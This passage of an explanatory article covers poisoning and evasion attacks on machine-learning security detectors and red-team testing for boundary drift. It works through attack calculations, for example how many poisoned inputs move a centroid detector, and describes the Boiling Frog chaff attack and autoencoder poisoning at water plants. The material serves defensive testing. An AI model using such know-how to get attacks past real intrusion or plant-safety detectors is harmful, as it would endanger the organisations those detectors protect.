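# Red-team testing of machine-learning detectors: mapping decision boundaries and detecting boundary drift

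## Detectors, decision boundaries and attacks on them

A machine-learning detector is a program that learns from examples which inputs to accept and which to flag. Organisations use these detectors to find network intrusions, malware, spam and false sensor readings in industrial plants. Normal activity changes over time, so operators retrain their detectors, and each retraining can move the decision boundary, the line between what a detector accepts and what it flags. An attacker who can get data into the retraining can move the boundary to their advantage. Red-team testing, in which defenders attack their own system, measures how well a detector resists known attacks and can also reveal that the boundary has moved.

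### Scores and thresholds

A detector first turns each input into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. For a web request, these might be the request's length and the frequency of each character in it. Each request is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and similar requests lie close together.

An anomaly detector learns from data that its operator takes to be normal, without examples of attacks. It could estimate how densely normal data fill every part of the space and flag whatever falls in a thin region. That takes a great deal of data when there are many features, as Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, point out, and it answers a bigger question than the detector faces. The detector only has to decide whether one particular point lies in a sparse area. The method they analyse, centroid anomaly detection, reduces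 the n training points to their mean c and scores a new input x by its distance from that mean:

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

s(x) = ‖x − c‖

The detector flags an input x if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold r. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but raises the false negative rate, the share of malicious inputs that the detector accepts. Security applications need both kinds of error to be very rare. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that trying to make both rare at once leaves models more open to attack.

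A classifier learns from labelled examples of each class, such as benign and malicious programs. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) summarises the standard account, in which training produces a discriminant function for each class and the classifier assigns an input to the class whose function gives the highest value. With two classes, this is equivalent to comparing a score with a threshold, as the anomaly detector does. The score is the malicious value minus the benign value, and the threshold is zero.

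In practice, the two designs differ in how they handle unfamiliar inputs. An anomaly detector can flag an attack that nobody has seen before, though it will also flag harmless novelties. A classifier has no built-in way to flag an input for being unfamiliar. Miller and colleagues describe a detector that learned from labelled examples of attacks. It caught the kinds of attack its designers had assumed but did poorly against an unknown strategy.

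### The decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes from accepted to flagged. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defines it as the border of the set of points that the detector classes as normal. A point lies on that border if both accepted and flagged points lie arbitrarily close to it. If the score is continuous, every border point has a score exactly equal to the threshold, so the boundary runs along a contour of the score. For a two-class classifier, it runs where the two discriminant functions are equal. In some models, such as decision trees, the score jumps past the threshold without ever equalling it, so the contour at the threshold is empty even though the border still exists.

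Two things make a detector's decision boundary harder to locate. Barreno and colleagues allow the accepted set to consist of several separate regions. The boundary then has several pieces, and tracing one reveals little about the rest. Programs and network packets are also discrete, so there may be no real input exactly on the boundary. A tester can still find two very similar inputs with different verdicts and conclude that the boundary passes between them.

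A small example detector makes the later calculations concrete. It accepts an input if the input lies within distance r = 1 of the mean of the last 1,000 inputs it accepted. The fixed radius comes from Barreno and colleagues, who analysed a sphere centred on the mean of its training data that admits a new training point only after classing it as normal. The limited memory comes from Kloft and Laskov. When the detector accepts a new input x, an old input x_old drops out, and the mean becomes

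c′ = c + (x − x_old) / n

Here n = 1,000, and each accepted input replaces the oldest one, shifting the mean by a thousandth of the distance between the two. The boundary is a circle when there are two features and a sphere when there are three. Its radius is 1, so a shift of 0.1 is a tenth of the radius.

Barreno and colleagues chose the sphere because it permits exact analysis and did not present it as the state of the art. Still, Kloft and Laskov list applications of the basic method in intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and the analysis of jet-engine vibration. They also note that the same rule, based on distance from the mean, can produce boundaries with complicated shapes when combined with a kernel, a function that compares inputs as if they lay in a richer space.

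The boundary of the example detector moves if the threshold changes, and it also moves if the score function changes. These are different events. Suppose that the detector has two features and its mean lies at (0, 0). The operator might raise the threshold from 1 to 1.1. Alternatively, retraining might leave the threshold alone and shift the mean to (0.1, 0), which changes the score of nearly every input. Three inputs show the difference:

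| Input | Before | After raising the threshold to 1.1 | After shifting the mean to (0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.05, 0) | 1.05, flagged | 1.05, accepted | 0.95, accepted |
| (0, 0.998) | 0.998, accepted | 0.998, accepted | 1.003, flagged |
| (−0.95, 0) | 0.95, accepted | 0.95, accepted | 1.05, flagged |

The verdict on (1.05, 0) changes in the same way in both cases, but a tester can distinguish the cases by their scores. Raising the threshold leaves every score unchanged and can only add accepted inputs. Shifting the mean changes how the inputs rank by score, so some inputs that were flagged now pass and some that passed are now flagged. The accepted circle stays the same size, so the total number of alarms may barely change even though the detector has become more lenient in one direction.

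For this reason, testers should record both the verdict and the score for each probe, a test input sent on purpose. Raw scores can change, however, without the boundary moving. If retraining doubled every score and the operator doubled the threshold, the boundary would stay where it was.

### Why retraining lets outsiders in

Boundary drift is a change in a detector's decision boundary from one version to the next, whatever the cause. Much of it is deliberate and useful. Kloft and Laskov observe that network traffic depends on the time of day and that the sequence of system calls on a computer depends on which applications are running. A detector that never updated would raise more and more false alarms as normal inputs changed (concept drift). A detector that kept every past input would adapt too slowly, because each new input would have less effect on the mean than the one before. Limiting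 the detector's memory avoids this.

A detector in service usually learns from the traffic it watches, and nobody verifies each item by hand, so an attacker can supply some of the training data. Kloft and Laskov describe the attacker's position in terms of file permissions. The attacker has no "write" permission to alter existing training data, but does have "append" permission, because anything new sent to the protected system can be added to it. In the example detector, each input that passes the test contributes a thousandth of the next mean, whoever sent it. Barreno and colleagues described the general problem in 2006. An adversary can try to shape how a detector changes as it learns, and a gradual attempt may be hard to notice.

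Vassilev and colleagues explain that operators of industrial control systems often retrain detectors on data from the running plant, because sensor signals drift as the plant operates. An attacker can exploit this routine retraining by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors while it takes place, so that the retrained detector later misses the real attack.

Attackers can poison a classifier's training data even when they don't control the labels. Companies that build malware classifiers collect files from threat-intelligence platforms, where attackers can submit their own files. Antivirus signatures or other outside methods then supply the labels. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning under these conditions clean-label poisoning. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an adversary with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns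 from email, useless. The poisoned spam contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject messages that people wanted.

### Attacks on training and attacks on a deployed detector

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by influence, specificity and security violation. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and use probing or other means to learn about the detector. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any success is enough. Security violation distinguishes integrity attacks, which get malicious inputs accepted, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable.

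Later work mostly uses the plainer terms evasion and poisoning. Evasion means altering a malicious input so that a deployed detector accepts it. Poisoning means manipulating training data so that the detector learns a boundary that suits the attacker. In the example detector, suppose that an attacker wants to send a malicious input whose score is 1.5. To evade the detector, the attacker changes the input until it lies within distance 1 of the mean but still does its damage. To poison the detector, the attacker leaves that input unchanged and sends other inputs that the detector accepts, moving the mean at least 0.5 towards the malicious input. Unlike evasion, successful poisoning of this kind moves the boundary, so a defender can look for that movement.

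The old and new terms do not match exactly. "Exploratory" attacks include both evasion and probing to learn the decision rule, which Miller and colleagues classify separately as reverse engineering. Authors also disagree about which attacks count as integrity attacks. Kloft and Laskov include their poisoning of a centroid detector, because its purpose is to get one malicious input accepted. Vassilev and colleagues list the poisoning of centroid-based anomaly detectors under availability, along with the industrial-control case, even though the harm in that case is a missed attack. Stating whether an attack raises the false negative rate or the number of false alarms avoids the dispute.

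The NIST taxonomy is the closest thing to a common standard. Its final March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, separates predictive AI, which includes most intrusion and malware detectors, from generative AI. It classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning attacks occur during training. They include data poisoning, where the adversary inserts or modifies training samples, and model poisoning, where the adversary controls the model's parameters. Evasion attacks occur during deployment. Backdoor poisoning involves both stages, because the attacker plants a behaviour during training that appears only when a later input contains a particular trigger.

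The same edition classifies attackers by what they want, what they can do and what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and may only be able to submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Kloft and Laskov argue for assuming a well-informed attacker for anomaly detectors, because someone who can listen to the same traffic can train a close copy of the detector.

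On 9 November 2026 NIST released the initial public draft of Special Publication 2400-102, the successor to its March 2025 edition, with comments due by 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others, 2026), keeps the arrangement by learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the new edition concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which are software that takes actions on its own to pursue a goal, and adds a separate index for them. It also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the 2025 edition used "AI". A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the new term, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains. The change does not narrow the subject to more powerful systems. The draft's wording may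 still change, so the March 2025 definitions remain the final ones.

### Red-team testing

In their 2025 glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as organised testing, often with an attacker's methods, that looks for weaknesses and unwanted behaviour in an AI system. To red-team a detector, the defender's staff or contractors send it the kinds of inputs an attacker would send and record the results. They may reverse-engineer the detector as an outside attacker would, but they can usually also see its scores, training data and earlier versions.

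One purpose of red-team testing is to measure a detector's resistance to evasion. The team alters malicious inputs by known methods and counts how many the detector accepts. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish that a learning system is secure, because they show only what happened and security concerns what could happen. Barreno and colleagues add that measuring performance under one type of attack invites adversaries to invent types that the evaluation leaves out. Both points are right about proofs of security, but the team can still use the result as a false negative rate for the methods it tested, and measure it again after every retraining.

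The other purpose is to record where the boundary lies, so that the team can compare a later version with a stored reference version that it trusts. Barreno and colleagues proposed a simple precursor in 2006. After each training, the operator would run a test set of known intrusions, variants of them and random points resembling them. A disproportionate number of misses could indicate a compromise. They called their defences speculative and left the question of effectiveness to future research.

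How well such a test set works depends heavily on where its points lie. If the mean of the example detector moves by 0.1 towards a group of known intrusions at distance 3, their scores fall to about 2.9. The detector still flags all of them, so the false negative rate on that set stays at zero. A boundary probe is a point that the tester chooses because it lies close to the decision boundary. With the same shift, a probe at distance 1.05 in the same direction goes from flagged to accepted, which reveals the shift long before the known intrusions start to get through.

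## How manipulated training data moves a boundary

Kloft and Laskov calculated how far an attacker can move the mean of a centroid detector by sending inputs that the detector accepts and learns from. They assume the attacker always knows the current mean. This distance depends on which old data the detector discards and how much of the new data the attacker supplies.

### The attacker's best input

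The target is again the malicious input at distance 1.5 from the example detector's mean. An input pulls the mean harder the further away it lies, but the detector discards anything further away than r. The best choice therefore lies exactly on the boundary, on the straight line from the mean towards the target:

x = c + r·a

Here a is a vector of length 1 that points from the original mean to the target. Once the detector has accepted this input, the boundary lies slightly further out, and the attacker can place the next input further out too. Kloft and Laskov measure progress as the distance the mean has moved in the target's direction, in radii:

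D_i = (c_i − c_0)·a / r

The subscript i counts the inputs the attacker has sent. The attack on the example detector succeeds when D reaches 0.5.

### What the detector forgets

Suppose for now that every new input comes from the attacker. Kloft and Laskov compare several rules for what a detector with a fixed memory of n inputs drops when it accepts a new one. The simplest rule drops a notional point at the current mean. A detector that uses this rule only has to store the mean, and it updates it by

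c′ = c + (x − c) / n

The attacker's best input lies one radius from the mean, so each input moves the mean by r/n. After i inputs,

D_i = i / n

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs 500 inputs. The same formula holds on average if the detector drops a random input, because a random input's average position is the mean.

The example detector drops its oldest input instead. Kloft and Laskov call this case essentially equivalent and give no separate formula for it, but it is somewhat worse for the defender. When the attack begins, the oldest inputs are legitimate ones that lie around the original mean. As the current mean moves away from them, dropping one of them moves the mean further still. If the legitimate inputs average exactly c_0, the update rule gives

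D_{i+1} = D_i + (D_i + 1) / n

D_i = (1 + 1/n)^i − 1

for the first n attack inputs. This reaches 0.5 after 406 inputs. Beyond the first thousand, the oldest inputs are the attacker's own, and the mean settles into moving two thousandths of a radius per input, which is twice the speed under the simplest rule.

With unlimited memory, the i-th attack input contributes only 1/(n + i) of the mean, so

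D_i = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

An attacker who needs a shift of D must therefore send at least n(e^D − 1) inputs. For n = 1,000, a shift of 0.5 takes at least 649 inputs. The table compares the rules for the same n.

| Shift needed, in radii | Drops the current mean or a random input | Drops the oldest input | Drops nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 406 | 649 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 694 | 1,719 |
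| 2 | 2,000 | about 1,160 | 6,390 |
| 5 | 5,000 | about 2,670 | about 147,400 |

The choice of rule matters mainly when the target is distant. Unlimited memory then forces the attacker to do a great deal of work, but it also prevents the detector from following concept drift. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large n as a compromise. Doubling n doubles the attacker's work in every column but halves the speed at which the detector adapts to legitimate changes.

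They also examined a rule in which the new input replaces the stored input most similar to it. In simulations with 100 stored inputs and between 2 and 100 features, the mean still moved in proportion to the number of attack inputs, and it moved faster when there were more features. The rule looks safer because replacing an input with a near copy should hardly move the mean, but with many features, even the nearest stored input is usually far away, so replacing it shifts the mean noticeably.

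These speeds determine how often a team has to test. Under the example detector's rule, a boundary probe at distance 1.05 in the target's direction goes from flagged to accepted after 49 attack inputs, and the target itself is accepted after 406. A team that runs its probes after every 100 accepted inputs has four chances to notice the change before the target gets through, but one that runs them after every 500 could miss the whole attack.

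### When the attacker supplies part of the data

Attackers rarely control all the traffic. Suppose that they supply a share v of the training data and that legitimate inputs supply the rest. The legitimate inputs now pull the mean back towards its original position, and the further it has moved, the harder they pull. The mean stops moving when the two forces balance. At that point a share v of the stored inputs lies on average one radius ahead of the mean, at D + 1, and the remaining inputs average 0:

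D = v(D + 1) + (1 − v)·0

D = v / (1 − v)

Kloft and Laskov prove this limit for the rule that drops the current mean, and they give the expected shift after i inputs, now counting legitimate inputs as well as the attacker's:

E(D_i) = (1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i) · v / (1 − v)

At a 10% share and n = 1,000, the expected shift is about 0.066 after 1,000 inputs and 0.104 after 3,000, and it never exceeds 0.111. The target needs a shift of 0.5, so the attack fails however long it continues. Solving the limit for v gives the smallest share that could succeed:

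v ≥ D / (1 + D)

For D = 0.5, that is a third of the training data. Limiting the attacker's share of the training data therefore protects the detector better than unlimited memory, which only slows the attack.

The formula gives an average, but Kloft and Laskov show that the variation around it shrinks towards zero as the memory grows and the attack continues. The result assumes that legitimate inputs average to the original mean throughout, which rules out concept drift, and that all of them lie within the original radius. It also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all of them during the attack, which Kloft and Laskov call artificial. As the accepted region moves, some legitimate inputs may fall outside it. The detector then stops learning from them, so they no longer pull the mean back and the attack speeds up.

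To remove that assumption, Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard. If the share of legitimate inputs that the detector flags exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe version and suspends learning. For legitimate data spread symmetrically around the mean, the expected shift then satisfies

E(D_i) ≤ (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With v = 0.1 and α = 0.005, the bound is 0.117, only slightly more than before. The safeguard hardly reduces the possible shift. It is useful because it stops the attacker from pushing out legitimate inputs and accelerating the shift.

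An attacker's share of the training data also depends on how much legitimate traffic the system gets. Someone who sends 100 requests an hour supplies half the data on a site with 100 legitimate requests an hour, but only 1% on a site with 9,900.

### Poisoning a detector of web attacks

Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on 2,950 real web requests from Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They used 69 exploits in 20 classes as malicious inputs and generated them with Metasploit, a penetration-testing toolkit. The features were the frequencies of three-byte sequences in each request.

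In one experiment, the attacker fully controlled the new data. The detector learned from 250 legitimate requests, with its radius set to flag one in a thousand of them, and each new request replaced the most similar stored one. For one exploit from each class, the researchers counted how many requests the attacker had to insert before the detector accepted the exploit. The number ranged from zero to 35% of the size of the original training set. The attack progressed linearly, at about half the speed of i/n.

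Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower progress to the difficulty of making real requests. The theoretically best input is a point in feature space, and there may be no sequence of bytes with exactly those features. They approximated each point by joining pieces of legitimate requests, then put the result in the body of a type of request for which servers are supposed to ignore the body. The resulting requests were long, so a defender might notice them.

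Another experiment examined how much of the traffic must come from the attacker. The exploits lay close to the boundary, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside it. The formula for the smallest share gave between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. The 15.2% figure was for an exploit against a Microsoft web server, and in the simulation the attack failed at a 14% share and succeeded at 16%.

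The agreement is good evidence for the formula on this data, though all the legitimate traffic came from one site. The distances also depend on the features and on how the attacker writes the exploit. An attacker who first disguises an exploit to bring it nearer the boundary needs less poisoning to get it past the detector, so a detector's resistance to evasion affects its resistance to poisoning.

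### Tilting a model of network traffic

Manipulated training data moves the centroid detector's accepted region without changing its shape. The boundaries of other detectors change in different ways. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector for unusual traffic volumes in a backbone network, the high-capacity core that carries traffic between cities or providers.

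The detector takes a list y of the traffic volumes on all the network's links and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which past measurements vary most. In Abilene, a US research network, four directions captured most of the variation. The detector treats these directions as normal. It splits each new measurement into a part y_n that lies along them and a remainder y_a, and flags the measurement if

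‖y_a‖² > Q

for a threshold Q. Any change along a normal direction, however large, leaves the remainder at zero. An attacker can exploit this by making the direction of a future attack look normal.

Suppose that legitimate traffic has a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and that the detector keeps only the direction with the larger variance. An attacker adds traffic at random times in the second direction, with a variance of 3.5. This raises the total variance there to 4.5, so the detector keeps that direction when it is next retrained, and an attack along it leaves no remainder. If the added variance had been only 2.5, the attacker would have achieved almost nothing. In this simple case the boundary shifts all at once, and a test just before the shift would give little warning.

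In the scenario of Rubinstein and colleagues, the attacker plans a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic that crosses the network to overwhelm a victim. To prepare for it, the attacker adds extra traffic, which they call chaff, along the same route. They compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

- An uninformed attacker knows nothing about current traffic and adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times.
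- A locally informed attacker knows the current volume on the link where the chaff enters, and adds more when that volume is already high. This increases the variance more efficiently.
- A globally informed attacker knows present and future volumes on every link and can add chaff anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues call this unrealistic and include it to find the limit of the method.

Even for the globally informed attacker, their calculation favoured adding chaff only along the route of the planned attack.

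Rubinstein and colleagues compared these attacks using real Abilene traffic from 2004. They trained the detector on one week of traffic with chaff added and tested it on the next. They simulated denial-of-service attacks by inserting a large volume of traffic into each of the 144 routes at each of the week's 2,016 five-minute intervals, and counted how often the detector missed it. A globally informed attacker who raised average link traffic by 10% increased the false negative rate tenfold, to 38%. With 30% more traffic the rate reached about 90%, though the researchers expect so much chaff would itself attract attention. The locally informed attacker did considerably worse, but they judged that strategy the best compromise for a real attacker because it needs only information an attacker could plausibly obtain.

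The limit of v/(1 − v) does not apply to this detector. In the centroid model, the attacker's inputs and legitimate inputs are separate training points. Here, chaff adds to the same link volumes as legitimate traffic, so an attacker who contributes a tenth of the volume can still alter every measurement in the training week.

### The Boiling Frog attack

Operators of such detectors typically retrain them every week. They train each new detector on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the previous detector flagged. This should protect the training data, but an attacker can get round it by manipulating the traffic only slightly at first.

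Rubinstein and colleagues call the method the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heating water. In the first week, the attacker adds so little chaff that the detector flags almost none of it. The unflagged chaff stays in the training data, so the next detector, although trained from scratch, treats slightly more variation along the route as normal. The attacker can then add more chaff in the second week without being flagged, and still more in the third. After some weeks, the attacker stops adding chaff and launches the denial-of-service attack.

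According to Rubinstein and colleagues, this raised the false negative rate as high as the one-week attacks did, with far less chaff but over a longer period.

They obtained this result on simulated traffic. Abilene's real traffic changed so much over the six months that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attack. The researchers therefore generated several weeks of artificial traffic from the patterns of a single real week, with daily cycles, random noise and occasional anomalies but no lasting change between weeks. They argue that stable traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so a failure there is strong evidence against it. This is a reasonable argument that the detector is weak, but the simulation does not show how an attacker would fare on the real network, where ordinary changes might undo the poisoning or help to conceal it. Rubinstein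 and colleagues did not know whether changes as large as Abilene's were typical of backbone networks or peculiar to their data.

### Detectors in industrial plants

Neural networks have no comparably simple formula for the shift, and early evidence suggested that some of them were hard to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input into a short code and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on an industrial plant's normal sensor readings reconstructs similar readings accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector uses the size of the reconstruction error as its score.

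The attacker in the study controls one sensor and can make it report false values, for example a low water level in a full tank, so that the plant keeps filling it. The plant's controller and the detector both receive the false value. Before the attack, the attacker sends milder false readings, and the detector learns from any it does not flag. The attacker also knows the network's parameters and its retraining schedule.

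Finding suitable readings is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. If T is the clean training data, P the poison, A the planned attack and w the network's parameters, the attacker looks for the P that minimises

error(A, w*), where w* = the w that minimises the training loss on T ∪ P

The poison must not raise an alarm, and the retrained detector must not raise false alarms on normal data. Kravchik and Shabtai tried two methods, interpolation and back-gradient optimisation. Interpolation starts from normal readings and tries a reading halfway to the planned attack. If the detector accepts it, the attacker adds it to the poison and continues from there; otherwise, the attacker takes a smaller step. Back-gradient optimisation traces the network's training steps backwards to calculate how a small change in the poison would change the final error on the attack.

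On artificial signals, both methods worked for moderate changes but sometimes needed more poisoned data than clean training data. Kravchik and Shabtai then turned to SWaT, a set of recordings from a small water-treatment plant that Singaporean researchers built for security experiments. Ten of its recorded attacks suited their scenario. They could not poison the detector to accept any of these at full strength. After they reduced the size of the false readings, the detector accepted four attacks, one of them without any poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the detection threshold stopped the other. They concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated" and recommended including more sensors.

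Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues largely reversed this conclusion in an extended study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022). They poisoned an autoencoder to accept all seven SWaT attacks they tried, in at least one configuration of the detector. They also succeeded with attacks from two other water-distribution datasets.

The two studies differ in how they represent the attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai used the false readings from the recordings, many of which lay far outside the range of the training data. In one attack, the water level was 1.8 on a scale where the highest level in training was 1. Kravchik and colleagues did not know the true readings behind the recorded false ones, so they recreated each attack by altering normal data. Their largest change equalled the full width of the normal range. They also left out three of the ten earlier attacks,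 including two with very large false readings, so their attacks were probably closer to what the detector had learned. This would explain much of the difference in results.

The later results still undermine the advice about sensors. Kravchik and Shabtai had stopped the poisoning for two attacks on the first water tank by modelling four signals instead of two. Kravchik and colleagues later modelled the same four signals, and their poisoning succeeded in every configuration they tried with interpolation. For one of these attacks, they needed between 2 and 19 poison samples, each a whole sequence of readings.

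Recorded data cannot show how a plant would respond to the poison, so Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant. Its controllers reacted to the false readings, changed other sensor values and sometimes shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. Using these models, they poisoned the detector for all four attacks they had designed, with 4 to 11 samples. Three of the attacks then raised no alarm, and the fourth raised one only just before the plant shut down, too late to help.

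A real attacker would face greater obstacles. Poison that Kravchik and colleagues prepared for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of neural network, although it reduced that network's error on the attack by a similar amount. The poison also took too long to calculate in real time. Together, the studies support a narrower claim than either makes alone, that a well-informed attacker can poison these detectors to accept attacks near the normal range. It is much harder to make them accept extreme readings or to poison an unfamiliar network.

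### Training that limits the shift

An operator can limit poisoning by limiting how much any small group of inputs can change the model. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard requires a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate, so they propose holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, and checking the rate before the detector trains on that data. In the 2012 journal version, they conclude that external constraints of this kind can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. However, these constraints do not make drift visible. If all legitimate inputs lie within 0.8 of the example detector's original mean, an attacker can move the mean by 0.2 without causing any false alarms.

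Another approach replaces the mean with a statistic that reacts less to extreme values. The median is the usual choice, since moving an extreme point further out does not change it. Suppose that the example detector used the median position along the target's direction as its centre and continued to accept all legitimate inputs. If a share v of the data lies on the attacker's side, the median moves to the point below which a fraction 1/(2(1 − v)) of the legitimate data lies. The size of this shift depends on how tightly the legitimate data cluster:

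| Attacker's share | Shift with the mean | Shift with the median, clustered data | Shift with the median, evenly spread data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| One third | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The median more than halves the shift when most legitimate inputs lie near the centre (here, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3), but it gives no advantage when they are evenly spread from −1 to 1.

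Rubinstein and colleagues applied the same idea to network traffic. Their alternative detector, ANTIDOTE, chooses its normal directions by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the data from their median, instead of the variance. A few large bursts of chaff can greatly raise the variance but hardly affect the median absolute deviation. ANTIDOTE also sets its threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more large remainders than the original method. On the Abilene data, it limited the attacker's success better than the original detector and protected nearly all the routes. Without poisoning, the two detectors had almost the same error rates.

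For autoencoders, Kravchik and colleagues tested simpler measures. Lowering the threshold made poisoning harder and sometimes impossible. On SWaT, they could lower it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Judging longer sequences of readings at once also helped, but slightly reduced accuracy. Their most promising measure combined two detectors, one for short sequences and one for long, and raised an alarm if either did. On artificial signals, an attack needed 8 poison samples against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 against the pair.

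The attack on the pair still succeeded. Kravchik and colleagues found that, given unlimited time, their methods could make the detector accept almost any attack on the artificial signals, except where the network's output range prevented it. In practice, operators have more chances to notice a longer attack, and normal changes in the plant may undo the poisoning before it works.

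## Testing against known evasion methods

Before running an evasion test, testers have to decide what they will allow themselves to do, because this heavily affects how many altered malicious inputs get past the detector.

### Specifying the attacker

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can say what result would disprove a claim of robustness. For example, evading detection and causing false alarms are different goals that need different tests.

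Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the detector works. The defender can still rely on a secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out by sending queries. A fixed random number added to every score fails the second condition, because the attacker can work it out by comparing the scores they see with the scores they expected. Testers should also state whether the attacker sees scores or only verdicts.

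Research on images usually limits how much an attacker can change a picture, so that it still shows the same thing. That limit matters less for malware because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a malicious program can change a great deal as long as it still does its damage. Testers of malware detectors therefore have to list the kinds of change an attacker can make.

The number of queries the attacker can make also matters. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises the many studies of network intrusion detectors that allow unlimited queries. A real attacker may lose access after a few flagged requests. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, includes the version of the model under attack among the things to record. A complete specification might read: "The attacker tries to get malware past the version deployed on 1 March.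 They see only verdicts, can add code to an Android app but not remove any, and have 20 submissions per app."

### Altered inputs must still work

The easiest way to simulate evasion is to change the numbers in a feature vector until the score falls below the threshold. However, there may be no real input with those features, as Kloft and Laskov found when they built their poisoned web requests. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space and distinguish it from the feature space, where the detector works. A function φ converts an object z into its feature vector x = φ(z). For software, generally no function converts a feature vector back into a program.

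Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on an attack in the problem space:

- The attacker must be able to make the changes. It is often possible to add code to a compiled program, for instance, but hard to remove any without breaking it.
- The altered object must still do what the original did. No procedure can decide this for all programs, so testers run a set of tests on both.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
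- The disguise must survive any ordinary processing that comes before the detector, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these constraints usually alters features that the attacker did not intend to alter. If the attacker wants to change the features by δ and makes a sequence of changes T to the object, the result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. Suppose that a malicious input to the example detector lies at (1.5, 0). Reducing the first feature by 0.6 would bring it to (0.9, 0), with a score of 0.9, and the detector would accept it. If the only working way to do this also raises the second feature by 0.5, the real input lands at (0.9, 0.5). Its score is 1.03, and the detector flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker, and for software it is generally impossible to calculate them in advance.

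Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same constraints. The reverse holds only if the attacker can produce any permitted combination of features, so a feature-space test can exaggerate a detector's weakness.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much invalid records can exaggerate the severity of evasion attacks. They ran seven standard attack algorithms against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an old but widely used collection of labelled network connections, and altered only the malicious records. They then checked the altered records against rules of network traffic. For example, a connection must have exactly one protocol, and a TCP connection can use only services that run over TCP. As many as 80.3% of the altered records broke the rules. Removing the invalid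 records reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52% to nearly 100%. Algorithms that changed every feature were the least suitable, and the one that made the smallest changes produced the fewest invalid records.

Even these corrected figures may be too high. The rules apply to feature values, so a record can satisfy all of them even if no real traffic matches it. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports a simple case of this, in which the evasion weakened or disappeared when the researchers saved their altered traffic as ordinary packet captures and read it back. *PLAA* (2026) avoids this problem by altering traffic at the packet level, and tests five kinds of simulated attack against six detectors. Some changes that helped evasion still conflicted with the attack, including one that raised the traffic rate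 of an attack that depends on being slow.

The direct way to check that an altered program still works is to run it. *Tarallo* (2025), which presents an attack on detectors that monitor how software behaves, ran the original and altered versions of malware five times each in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs. The altered version kept its function in 89% of cases. Repeated runs are necessary because many programs behave slightly differently each time, and a tester who compared only single runs could mistake that variation for damage.

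Feature-space tests remain common because they take little effort to run. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes a careful one, in which the researchers shifted 15,000 malicious network flows by varying amounts towards the average benign flow. They kept packet counts as whole numbers, all values non-negative, retransmitted bytes no greater than total bytes, and the protocol unchanged. Even so, they warn that the altered flows may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, likewise treat their feature-space results as a weakness of the model and do not claim that every altered flow is possible. Such a test is useful for comparing two versions of a detector, but its evasion rate does not predict what a real attacker would achieve.

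### Families of evasion

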